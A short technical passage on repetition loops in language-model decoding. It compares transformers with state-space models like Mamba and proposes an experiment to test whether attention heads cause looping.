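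Pure recurrent and state-space models offer a sharper contrast because they have no attention heads. They compress what they have read into a fixed-size state, which they update with each token. Ran-Milo notes that models based on Mamba, a state-space design, don't develop attention sinks. The earlier argument that greedy decoding must eventually loop also applies to these models, because a computer stores their state with limited precision, but it is no better at explaining loops within a few thousand tokens. A more informative test would train a transformer and a state-space model on the same text, then compare how often they loop on the same prompts. If they looped about equally often, attention heads would probably not be the main cause.
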